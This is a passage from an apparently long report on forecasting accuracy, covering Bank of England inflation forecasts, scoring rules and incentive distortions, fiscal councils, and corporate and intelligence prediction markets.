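The Bank's 2026 evaluation compared its forecasts for 2015–25 with several statistical models. The simplest predicts inflation from past inflation alone. Its typical error was 3.2 times the Bank's for the current quarter and 1.2 times one year ahead, but the same as the Bank's two and three years ahead. COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, was as accurate as the published forecast one year ahead, and its error was about 10% smaller beyond that. Staff judgment and committee discussion therefore greatly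 improved the near-term forecast but not the long-term one. The comparison gives COMPASS a slight advantage, because staff used a recent version with an improved treatment of energy.

### What Bernanke found wrong

Bernanke's most serious criticism concerned the Bank's tools. Staff worked with outdated software that made it hard to find a data series or draw a chart, and they often copied results by hand from one model to another. The COMPASS model used 18 economic variables, lacked detailed energy and financial sectors, and assumed that people always expect inflation to return to 2% in the long run. Staff had stopped using it to estimate the effects of interest-rate changes, and they adjusted its results using other models and their own judgment. Preparing each forecast left them little time to repair the system.

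He also found that the Bank gave its staff little reason to specialize. Staff who answered a survey had spent an average of about three years in their current role. Many believed that changing jobs was the best way to get promoted, and 45 had been promoted only by applying for a vacancy, compared with 18 who had been promoted only within their role.

The forecast also belonged to the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates. Staff drafted it, then members added their own judgments and approved the result as their collective view, with no formal way to dissent. Each new forecast started from the previous one, with small changes for new data, and old judgments carried over. Bernanke warned that this habit, which he called incrementalism, could delay recognition that the economy had changed.

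These faults did not make the Bank noticeably less accurate than its peers. European Central Bank staff produce their forecasts with little or no input from policymakers, and their errors in the surge were slightly larger than the Bank of England's. Comparisons between economies are rough, but they give no reason to think that committee ownership made the Bank's forecasts much less accurate. Either poor tools matter little when large shocks dominate, or most central banks had similar weaknesses. Bernanke allowed for the second possibility, writing that any deficiencies of method were characteristic of central banks in general.

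His twelve recommendations were mainly about making better decisions with forecasts that will often be wrong. He urged the Bank to publish alternative scenarios, such as the effect of a jump in energy prices, and to regularly work out how much of each past error came from bad luck, bad models or bad judgment. The 2026 evaluation is part of the Bank's response.

### Forecasts that assume a policy

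The Bank's central forecast is conditional, meaning that it takes certain future events as given, so it has never been simply the Bank's best guess. The Bank assumes that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect, that the government will do only what it has announced, and that energy prices will broadly follow futures prices. Committee members may not believe any of these assumptions, but using them lets the members avoid taking a public position on their own next moves or the government's.

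They also produce forecasts that the committee probably did not believe. In February 2021 the Bank forecast high unemployment because it had to assume that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, would end on schedule. Almost everyone expected the government to extend the scheme, and it soon did. In August 2022 the Bank assumed that the government would do nothing about soaring energy bills, and forecast a long recession and inflation of 13.1% in the last quarter of that year. Inflation in that quarter was 10.8%.

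The interest-rate assumption also caused problems. In August 2021 markets expected a rise of 0.45 percentage points, but the Bank then raised its rate by 5.15 points in under two years. Coroneo's chart of market expectations since 2004 shows that markets have often predicted the Bank's decisions poorly. In 2010 and 2011, for instance, they expected increases that did not happen.

Scoring a conditional forecast as if it were a plain prediction therefore mixes mistakes about the economy with mistakes in the assumptions. Some central banks avoid part of the problem by publishing a forecast of their own interest rate. Bernanke left that choice for later and advised the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast. Coroneo suggests handing the forecast entirely to the staff, who could then use a realistic path for interest rates without committing the policymakers to it. The Bank's committee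 used to present its forecast as its best collective judgment, but the Bank has since required only that a majority agree it is a reasonable baseline.

### Correcting repeated errors

The Oxford econometricians Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025) argue in *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation* that the Bank could have forecast inflation much better even with the same shocks. They accept that nobody could have predicted the shocks, but they blame slow reactions for part of the failure. If a forecaster's estimates are too low month after month, and by growing amounts, the old trend has probably ended.

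*A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) sets out the correction and tries it on UK prices. The model fits a trend line to the logarithm of the monthly price level, so a constant slope means constant inflation. Each month the forecaster compares the new figure with the forecast made the month before.

1. When a miss is too large to be chance, the forecaster adds a correction for that month equal to the miss. The model now matches the latest figure, but its trend is unchanged.
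2. The forecaster waits for the next month's figure. If a one-off event or a measurement error caused the first miss, the next forecast should be accurate. A second, larger miss in the same direction suggests that the trend itself has changed.
3. The forecaster tests whether one new term can replace both corrections. The candidates are a single jump in prices, a new straight trend, and a new trend that starts steeply and then flattens.
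4. The forecaster keeps the term that fits best and forecasts from it until the next large miss.

The flattening trend adds ψ × ln(k + 1) to the old trend line in the kth month after the change, where ψ sets the size of the addition. In the first month it adds ψ × ln 2, which should roughly equal the first miss. In April 2021 the price level was 0.70% above the forecast, so ψ is about 0.70 / 0.693, or 1.01%. The forecast for the second month is 1.01 × ln 3, or 1.1%, above the old line, and the forecast for the third month is 1.4% above it. The forecaster can estimate the new trend from the first miss and use the second to confirm it.

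Castle and colleagues found that prices changed course four times in three years. Forecast errors in April and May 2021 revealed the first change, errors in October and November 2021 the second, and errors in April and May 2022 the third. After the third correction, the model tracked prices through the peak of inflation and the first months of its fall, up to September 2023, with a typical error of 0.47%. Price growth slowed in October 2023, and the model needed a fourth correction. In INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, Hendry says that Bernanke's review left out equally important recommendations about how to forecast.

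The method would not have prevented the 8.2-point miss. Each corrected forecast failed at the next change, and the largest energy shock had not yet happened in August 2021. The method would have helped mainly in the months after each shock, by showing that prices were not about to return to their old path.

The test was also easier than forecasting at the time. Castle and colleagues used only the data available at each step, but they designed the exercise after the surge and chose the shape and starting date of each new trend knowing that prices had risen sharply. Their measure of prices includes homeowners' housing costs and peaked lower than the index the Bank targets. They acknowledge that the correction can make forecasts worse if the first miss was a one-off, so they normally wait for a second miss. In their simulations, using a new trend when the old one still held did only slight harm.

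The Bank's own evidence only partly supports Castle and colleagues. Staff tested whether the size of past revisions to the inflation forecast predicted later errors, as it would if the Bank routinely reacted too little to news. They found no clear sign of this, but a test that covers ten years could easily miss 18 months of slow reactions. The Bank's errors for the current quarter were small, typically 0.2 points in 2022–25, because staff reset the start of each forecast to match the latest data. However, forecasts one to three years ahead drifted back toward 2% too soon, and the two-year forecasts were repeatedly too low.

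### Long-range political forecasts

Political forecasting is a third subject, with little theory and, at long range, almost no feedback. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on 284 experts whose predictions about world affairs he had collected over nearly two decades. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

A shorter forecasting horizon may explain much of the Canadian intelligence analysts' lead over these experts. The horizon also affects accuracy within a single group. In the ACE tournaments, even untrained volunteers working alone grew much more accurate as a question neared its end, because the answer was becoming clearer.

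In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) tested much longer horizons, using forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

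A nuclear program takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognize, while borders often change after a sudden collapse, as in the Soviet Union in 1991. If this is why specialists forecast nuclear programs better than border changes, the subject determines whether expertise helps at all. The subject also determines whether experts can improve with practice, since someone who makes 25-year forecasts will see only one or two sets of results in a career.

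### Whether the same subject gives the same score

If accuracy depended only on the subject, organizations that forecast the same thing would be equally accurate, and a single organization would be more accurate on some subjects than on others. The second prediction holds up well. The US National Hurricane Center uses the same staff and routines to forecast where a storm will go and how strong it will be. In *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report that the center's forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks in 2025 beat its average for the previous five years at every range, while its forecasts of storm strength were less accurate in a difficult season.

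Kanngiesser and Willems, two Bank of England economists, found a similar divide in the Bank's forecasts. In *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, they report that the Bank forecasts inflation less accurately than growth, unemployment or wages, and they attribute this to greater uncertainty in inflation itself. But a subject can become harder or easier to predict. Between 2015–19 and 2022–25, the Bank's typical one-year error rose from 0.6 to 3.7 points for inflation and from 0.9 to 3.1 for wage growth.

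Inflation forecasts fit the prediction that organizations forecasting the same subject will have similar accuracy. The Bank's one-year errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of Consensus Economics, and typical errors during the surge were 4.60 points for the Bank and 4.67 for Consensus Economics. Coroneo compared the Bank with a British Treasury survey of about 30 forecasters over 20 years and found almost no significant differences. In the American data, the Kalshi prediction market and a survey of professionals also did about equally well on core inflation.

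Forecasters can have similar scores without having reached the limit of accuracy. Coroneo points out that outside forecasters may share the Bank's assumption about interest rates, and they also use the same official statistics and can read the Bank's published forecasts. If Castle and colleagues are right, all of them made the same avoidable mistake. Forecasters can also disagree substantially and still have similar scores. In 2021 the Bank overestimated the UK's annual growth by about 10 points in one quarter while outside forecasters underestimated it by a similar amount, yet their typical errors over the whole surge were 3.75 and 3.90.

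Weather services differ in accuracy even though they forecast the same atmosphere. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its lead over other global centers has grown for forecasts of the upper air several days ahead. An organization can therefore stay ahead of its rivals in a predictable subject, perhaps partly because feedback is fast. A weather center that sees its scores every day can tell whether a change to its model worked, while a central bank may wait years and still not know whether its forecasts improved because of a better model or a calmer economy.

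Unemployment is the clearest case in which the Bank of England's forecasts were less accurate than they could have been. The typical error of a model that uses only past unemployment was about a third of the Bank's for the current quarter and 80% of the Bank's one year ahead. The furlough assumption explains part of this, but the Bank found large errors in other periods too. From 2015 to 2025, its unemployment forecasts were too high on average at every horizon, and an internal review had already found the same bias in 2015.

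## How incentives inside an organization change its forecasts

The Bank of England's unemployment forecasts were too high on average for a decade. A faulty model can cause repeated errors in one direction, but so can an organization's incentives. A finance ministry that forecasts strong growth can put off spending cuts, and an intelligence analyst who warns of every possible war never has to explain missing one. If such incentives matter, an organization could hire skilled people, combine their judgments well and still publish poor forecasts.

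### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports r, the algebra that splits the Brier score into parts also gives the score the forecaster should expect:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (r − p)² is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report gives the lowest expected score.

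A proper scoring rule protects honesty only if forecasters care about the score itself. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that organizations rarely pay people according to a proper score outside experiments. They usually rank forecasters and give prizes to those at the top.

### A prize for first place

Suppose 100 people enter a forecasting contest on ten unrelated events, and all correctly believe that each event has a 70% chance of happening. If everyone reports 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 1% chance of the prize. An entrant who reports 100% for every event while the others report 70% wins outright if at least nine of the ten happen, which has a 15% chance. That entrant's expected Brier score is 0.30, against 0.21 for the honest entrants (lower is better), so the contest rewards a worse forecast.

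*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* describes a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which two forecasters each want a good score and a bonus for beating the other. If both believe an event has a 70% chance and one reports 70%, the other can report 71%. This worsens the second forecaster's expected score by only 0.0001 and raises their chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The first forecaster then has a reason to report 72%. Such misreporting also occurs in real competitions.

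A longer contest weakens the temptation to exaggerate. With 100 unrelated questions, an entrant who always forecasts 100% would beat the honest entrants less than once in 1,000 contests. Length helps much less if all 100 questions depend on one election.

### Blame for the latest mistake

The public, as Tetlock and Mellers remarked of the Canadian analysts, is harder on someone who misses a war than on someone who warns of a war that never comes. Suppose an agency shares this attitude and counts the squared error w times as heavily when the event happens. An analyst who believes p then does best by reporting

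wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Suppose an agency penalizes forecasts by their squared error and multiplies the penalty by four when the event happens. An analyst who believes that war has a 10% chance minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 31%. If the agency multiplies the penalty by nine, the best report is 50%. If it punishes only misses, the best report is 100%, however unlikely the analyst thinks war is.

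The formula multiplies the analyst's odds by w and leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged. A reader who knew w could undo the distortion, but w may change with each scandal. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that such shifts occur in American intelligence agencies. Critics blamed the agencies for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for connecting too much of it when they judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency that has just missed a threat lowers its threshold for issuing warnings, gains a reputation for false alarms, and raises the threshold again.

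Moving a threshold does not improve anyone's ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. Suppose analysts are judging whether authoritarian regimes are unstable, and half of the regimes are. The evidence of instability averages 0 for stable regimes and 1 for unstable ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so the groups overlap. The table shows what happens when the same analysts use different thresholds.

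| Evidence needed for a warning | Unstable regimes that draw a warning | Stable regimes that draw a warning | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (after a missed collapse) | 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 1 (after a false alarm) | 50% | 16% | 67% |

Tetlock and Mellers propose this cycle as an explanation but did not measure it. Two failures concerning different threats are weak evidence for a repeating pattern, and Tetlock and Mellers acknowledge that nobody knows how much more accurate the agencies could become. Blame can also simply make analysts cautious, which may be why the Canadian analysts were most underconfident on the questions that mattered most. Tetlock and Mellers add that agencies facing criticism have a reason to obscure their track records, since a clear record gives critics more to criticize.

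They propose that agencies score probabilities and let policymakers decide how much risk justifies action. They also want political opponents to agree in advance on tests that could change their minds. An agency could then show that it had become better at telling stable regimes from unstable ones, which would reduce both misses and false alarms.

### Answering for results or for method

According to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), intelligence analysts are often held accountable more for following procedures than for being right. Many psychologists had favored this arrangement because they worried that people held accountable for results they only partly control become anxious, defend their earlier choices and think less carefully.

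Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for method during the fourth ACE season, with 1,850 volunteers and 137 questions over ten months. They gave everyone in the main comparison the same 90-minute training, then randomly assigned people to be accountable for accuracy, method or both. Those accountable for accuracy received Brier scores and a ranking. Those accountable for method received a monthly score out of 100, based half on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as frequent updating, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations.

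The table gives the score of each group's averaged forecast, on the 0-to-2 scale, and how often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The group judged on accuracy had an error score 16% lower than the group judged on method. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but a gap opened on later ones, possibly because people judged on accuracy learned more from their results. Averaged over the season, the gap between individuals was small, at about 0.02.

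The method group did worse even though people who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate in all three groups. Deliberate gaming probably doesn't explain this, because forecasters did not know the exact scoring formula. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who have to show good method stick to standard practice even when the situation calls for something else.

Forecasters who had to answer for their method did help their colleagues. When an explanation changed a reader's forecast, it improved the forecast 85% of the time, whichever group had written it, so more persuasive explanations spread more useful information. The group that answered for both method and results was only slightly less accurate and kept most of this benefit, which makes the mixed arrangement attractive to an organization whose staff work together.

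Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy with forecasters who were not held accountable at all. The first group scored 0.282 and the second 0.411. This gap is much larger, but it is weaker evidence because the groups were not well matched and the second group also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably matters little, since untrained forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy scored 0.269, but the lack of feedback may matter a great deal.

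These volunteers risked neither salary nor promotion, and they got results on their forecasts about three times a month. An economist who makes three-year forecasts gets results so slowly that judging the economist by outcomes would mostly reward luck. It makes more sense to judge the economist's method, which is the only thing a manager can assess in time.

### Governments that forecast their own budgets

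Finance ministries have an obvious reason to prefer optimistic forecasts. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments forecast more growth and healthier budgets than they got.

| Years ahead | Growth forecast too high by | Budget balance forecast too high by |
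|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 points | 0.2% of GDP |
| Two | 1.1 points | 0.8% of GDP |
| Three | 1.8 points | 1.5% of GDP |

The budget balance worsened by about half a percent of GDP for each percentage point that growth fell short of the forecast, so optimism about growth accounts for much of the optimism about budgets. Both kinds of optimism were greater in booms. Governments overestimated growth three years ahead by a further 0.67 points for every percentage point that GDP was above its trend. In 2001 the White House forecast surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped persuade Congress to cut taxes and raise spending. The forecast soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

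Honest error could explain some of this. Many of the European records cover only 2001 to 2009, so the financial crisis, which few forecasters anticipated, strongly affects the averages. A comparison with private forecasters is better evidence because they faced the same surprises. Frankel cites a study of Japan in which official growth forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high over 16 months and significantly less accurate than private ones.

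Members of the euro area must keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and a government can appear to comply by forecasting that it will. Frankel found that in forecasts made two years ahead, countries under this rule were more optimistic about their budgets than other countries by about 0.9% of GDP, mainly during booms. The differences one and three years ahead were smaller and could be due to chance. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* adds that, every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries with deficits above 3% forecast that they would fall below the limit.

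Canada, by contrast, overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, after it strengthened its commitment to a balanced budget, perhaps because the government wanted a margin against missing the target. But budget rules cannot fully explain optimistic forecasts. The United States and the United Kingdom were outside the euro, and they still overestimated their budget balances by around 3% of GDP three years ahead. Some of the optimism may be sincere, like that of Google employees who were too hopeful about their company in an internal prediction market that rewarded accuracy.

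### The International Monetary Fund

An international organization's shareholders and borrowers can give it reasons to bias its forecasts. *The political economy of IMF forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008) examined forecasts for 157 countries from 1999 to 2005 by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Countries that voted in the UN General Assembly with the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, received lower inflation forecasts as their own elections approached. A low inflation forecast makes a government look better to voters.

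The IMF forecast lower inflation for countries that owed it a lot of money. Dreher and colleagues call this "defensive forecasting", since a lender looks better when its borrowers seem to be recovering. The IMF also forecast lower inflation for countries with fixed exchange rates, possibly because predicting high inflation could unsettle the currency.

These are associations, and the result for borrowers may have a more innocent explanation. The IMF lends on condition that governments change their policies, and its staff may assume that the governments will keep their promises. The link with UN votes is harder to explain this way, particularly because it appeared near elections.

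*Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2012) found that governments' budget forecasts were no worse than those of international organizations, and that the international organizations' forecasts also showed political distortion. Handing forecasts to an outside body may therefore replace one set of pressures with another.

### Independent fiscal councils

Many countries have set up a fiscal council, a nonpartisan public institution that writes the official economic and budget forecasts or checks the government's. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) lists 54 in operation at the end of 2024.

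*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) studied 27 European Union countries. Its statistical model compares each country's forecasts with and without a council, after removing whatever affected all countries in the same year. The study examined both the direction and size of the forecast errors.

Forecasts became less optimistic when a council was present, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance in most versions of the model. The clearer result was that the typical error in the primary balance, which is the budget balance before interest payments, was smaller by about 1% of GDP, though this was only marginally significant. Growth forecasts did not become more accurate. Beetsma and colleagues suggest that private growth forecasts already restrain governments, whereas without a council, nobody outside the finance ministry knows enough to challenge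 its budget figures. They also found, as Frankel had, that countries with stronger budget rules made rosier budget forecasts.

Forecast errors could shrink without a clear change in their average if governments had been too optimistic in some years and too cautious in others. Governments may also have founded councils just after a crisis had made their forecasts unusually bad, in which case errors would have fallen anyway. Two-thirds of the 39 councils that existed in 2016 had started after 2007.

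*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) has the strongest design so far. It covers 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019, where governments introduced councils in different years. It compares the change in forecast errors after a country creates a council with the change over the same years in countries without one. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts fell after four to five. The delay is what one would expect if a council works by building a reputation that makes bad forecasts embarrassing, and it makes a simple rebound from one bad year a less likely explanation.

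In December 2025, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions* still called for more data-driven analysis of whether fiscal councils work in different kinds of country.

### What independence cannot remove

Frankel's figures allow a rough estimate of how much more accurate official growth forecasts would be without bias. One year ahead, the forecasts were 0.4 percentage points too high on average, but the errors varied around that average by about 2.4 points. Removing the bias would therefore barely reduce the typical error, which is 2.43 points (the square root of 0.4² + 2.4²). Three years ahead, removing the bias would cut the typical error from about 4.2 points to 3.8. Correcting the extra optimism in booms as well would cut it to about 3.3, but Frankel measured the booms afterwards, and a forecaster in the middle of one cannot be sure how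 far above trend the economy is.

Seven institutions that forecast Austria's growth, including the IMF, the European Commission and three Austrian bodies, answered to different authorities but made the same large mistake. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) reports that all seven predicted growth of about 1% for 2013, when the economy shrank by 0.3%, and that their average error in normal years was 0.54 percentage points. The Austrian specialists were no more accurate than the international bodies.

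Britain has gone further than most countries by making an independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), write the official forecast. The law requires the OBR to assess its accuracy at least once a year, according to its *Forecast evaluation report* (OBR, 2026). Although it has no election to win, the OBR still underestimated government borrowing by about £60 billion across successive forecasts, according to the GB News article *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought* (Sledge, 2026). The OBR attributes a large part of its errors for 2024–25 to shocks, especially the jump in energy prices in 2022.

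Independent forecasters can also become targets for blame. The OBR's chair resigned in late 2025 after outsiders gained early access to one of its reports, and the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) describes the parliamentary inquiry that followed. In *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), the committee urged policymakers not to blame the forecaster for hard choices and said that calls for reform often come from a wish to spend more. If a council depends on policymakers for its budget or leadership, it may start to correct them less often.

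### Forecasts meant to warn or persuade

Someone can bias a forecast without cheating. Frankel allows that budget officials may know spending will overrun and still publish an ambitious figure, to get the best final result they can. A warning that works can also look like an error. Tetlock and Mellers point out that if someone in an intelligence agency had held usable evidence of the 11 September plot, the attacks would not have happened. A scorekeeper would then have marked the warning as a false alarm.

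An analyst can usually warn without misstating the odds. If failing to prepare for a war would do 19 times as much harm as a needless alert, a government should prepare once the chance of war reaches 5%. The analyst can report 5% and recommend preparing. If the warning itself may prevent the event, the analyst can give two probabilities, one if the government acts and one if it does nothing, although only one of them can be checked against what happens.

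Exaggeration may get ministers to act on a first warning when they would have ignored a 5% risk, but readers who discover the habit will discount later warnings, including sincere ones. Official budget forecasts are a discouraging example of the same tactic. If optimistic forecasts had worked as targets, deficits would have fallen toward them. Frankel argues that they had the opposite effect in the boom of 2002–07, because governments that had forecast an end to their deficits saw no need to raise taxes or cut spending.

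## Whether forecasting systems survive inside working organizations

Prediction markets offer one way around these pressures. An employee who knows that a project is running late may not want to tell the boss, but can bet against the deadline and gain if right. More than 20 large firms have tried internal markets, including Siemens, Microsoft and General Electric, and the American and British governments have run similar systems for their analysts. The company markets with the best records made more accurate forecasts than the firms' own experts, yet most firms dropped theirs after a trial.

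### Markets at three firms

The fullest evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), which analyzes trading at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a conglomerate that refines oil and makes chemicals and paper. The 2015 journal version calls Koch "Firm X".

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
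| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 invited employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Company goals | Weekly sales, new car features | The economy, commodity prices |
| Reward | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Lottery for $100 gift certificates | Recognition for the best traders |
| Market's squared error compared with experts' | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

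Google's employees traded with one another in an artificial currency. Ford and Koch used an automated market maker of the kind Hanson devised, which suits markets with few traders.

Ford's market faced the strongest benchmark, the expert sales forecasts that the company uses to order parts and plan production. The experts therefore have good reason to be careful. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each expert forecast with the market price just before the expert issued it. The market was more accurate, but the test covered only six models over 13 weeks, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two were equally good. The expert forecasts also contained information that the price did not reflect, since the best combination of the two gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38.

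The comparisons at Google and Koch were easier for the markets to win, because neither firm had formal forecasts of most of these quantities. Organizers had instead asked a knowledgeable colleague, such as the manager of Gmail, to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz treated the middle of those ranges as that person's forecast. Someone helping to set up a question may put in less effort than someone whose job is to answer it. The researchers also had ties to two of the firms, as Cowgill had helped create Google's market and Zitzewitz had worked at both Google and Ford.

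Prices in the prediction markets at Google and Koch fairly closely matched how often events happened. Prices in Ford's market on car features were much less accurate. Traders there bet on whether a focus group would show enough interest in each of 48 ideas, and they overrated any idea on which employees were divided. Those ideas almost never reached the required level of interest. Ford later said that trading in this market had helped persuade it not to offer a built-in bike carrier or vacuum cleaner. Since the prices were too high, a low price was probably a safe reason to drop an idea.

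### Optimism that wore off

In Google's internal prediction market, employees were most optimistic about their own work. They priced the chance of a project finishing on schedule about 24 percentage points too high, after allowing for other biases. They showed no clear optimism about the number of users or product quality, and were slightly pessimistic about outside news.

People assigned to a project and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to bet on success. They may have wanted to impress management, but some of the optimism looks sincere. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the market's prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 points higher the next day, then fell back. Lasting good news about the company would have kept them higher, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the rise to mood. New employees, most of them straight from university, were also unusually optimistic,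 perhaps because they had not yet learned that Google set goals it expected to miss about a third of the time.

After two and a half years, the optimism had almost disappeared. Experienced traders profited by betting against it. Traders who did well in one quarter tended to do well in the next, and those who did badly were more likely to stop trading. The market therefore improved partly because traders learned and partly because weak traders left, which fits the view that some people forecast better than others.

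A company market may therefore need a year or more to perform at its best, and many firms close theirs sooner. Koch's traders averaged 220 trades each over almost five years, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford, and the Koch market's prices showed almost no bias. The traders' task was also easier in one respect, because few of them had the kind of personal stake in the price of oil or the unemployment rate that an engineer has in a deadline.

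### Why Google's market ended and came back

Google's market influenced at least one decision. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive admitted that Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a leader for a new project, and joked about how heavily employees had bet against the goal. The company changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and it met the goal that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz considered opening markets on a random selection of goals to test whether markets improved results in general, but found that Google had too few goals to detect any plausible effect.

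Google's internal prediction market closed. *Mantic Monday*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based partly on conversations with Google employees, reports that the market's founders left and nobody knew what to do with it. The post also quotes Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who explained that the company most wanted odds on secret matters such as acquisitions, but anyone who saw the price would then hold inside information under US securities law. The market covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals but left out those that mattered most to the share price, such as advertising revenue.

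In 2020 another group of employees started a new market to deal with the uncertainty of the pandemic. Schwarz and Taylor (2021), in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, report more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees, on subjects such as Covid-19 and engineering deadlines. They describe the first 200 probability questions as fairly well calibrated, but their article promotes Google's cloud services and does not compare the predictions with a baseline or with experts.

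The new market again attracted participants but had less effect on decisions. Employees told Astral Codex Ten that they had seen no evidence of executives paying much attention to it. Its most popular use was helping staff guess when they would have to return to the office.

### The intelligence community's market

The US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network in 2010. Analysts traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. According to Tetlock, the Good Judgment Project outperformed this market.

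Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared it with the agencies' written reports. They drew 99 questions from 41 reports and posted them on the market. The reports expressed uncertainty in words, so the researchers recruited five experienced analysts who had not traded in the market to turn the words into numbers. For each question, a reader followed four steps:

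1. Give a personal probability.
2. Read the report and state the probability it implied.
3. State what the report implied in the light of later events.
4. Give a revised personal probability.

The probabilities that readers found in the reports missed the outcomes by an average of 0.416, compared with 0.302 for the market's. The market had the advantage of later news, because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after a report came out. But its lead was 0.170 for the shortest delays and 0.017 for delays over 50 days. If later news had produced the lead, it should have grown with the delay.

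Mandel reanalyzed the same data and added the readers' own forecasts to the comparison. The scores are Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Analysts working alone, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What the analysts took the report to imply | 0.252 |
| Analysts working alone, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five analysts had matched the market without a crowd, so the market's lead over the reports does not show that combining forecasts made the difference. Mandel also suspects that the readers could not set their own opinions aside. Their personal forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they found in the reports, so the reports' score may partly reflect the readers' own opinions.

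Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answer that any two sensible forecasts of the same events will be correlated. A better test compares one reader's opinion with another reader's interpretation, because the first can't influence the second. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same person. They conclude that personal opinion explains only about 12% of the variation in the interpretations. They add that they meant to score the reports as readers understand them, since the people who wrote them may never have had a number in mind.

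This defense is fair, because a minister is also a reader. But it leaves open how accurate the authors were, and the readers often disagreed about what the authors meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. Vague wording had caused the same problem in the Canadian reports.

The score of 0.150 needs particular caution because it may be a calculation error. Mandel reports a standard deviation of 0.355 for it, almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. To produce that spread, nearly every forecast would have to be 0% or 100%, yet Stastny and Lehner mention a reader who settled on 25%. Their own count shows a smaller benefit from reading the reports. Forecasts improved in 113 cases and got worse in 91, a difference that could be due to chance.

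None of these forecasts was impressive against a simple baseline. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened, so forecasting 0% every time would have scored about 0.18, slightly better than the market. The market did separate likely events from unlikely ones, since about half of the events it rated above 60% happened, compared with a tenth of the rest. But it overestimated the chance of most events, and the reports did so even more. Calibration error was 0.047 for the market and 0.097 for the reports, compared with 0.016 for the Canadian analysts. The difference in calibration between the market and the reports probably accounts for most of the market's lead, and an editor could have reduced it afterwards.

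The reports were still useful apart from their forecasts. In 37 cases, readers moved their own probability away from the report's conclusion, and 32 of those changes improved their accuracy. Stastny and Lehner suggest that agencies use crowds to estimate what will happen and written analysis to explain why.

### What became of the government platforms

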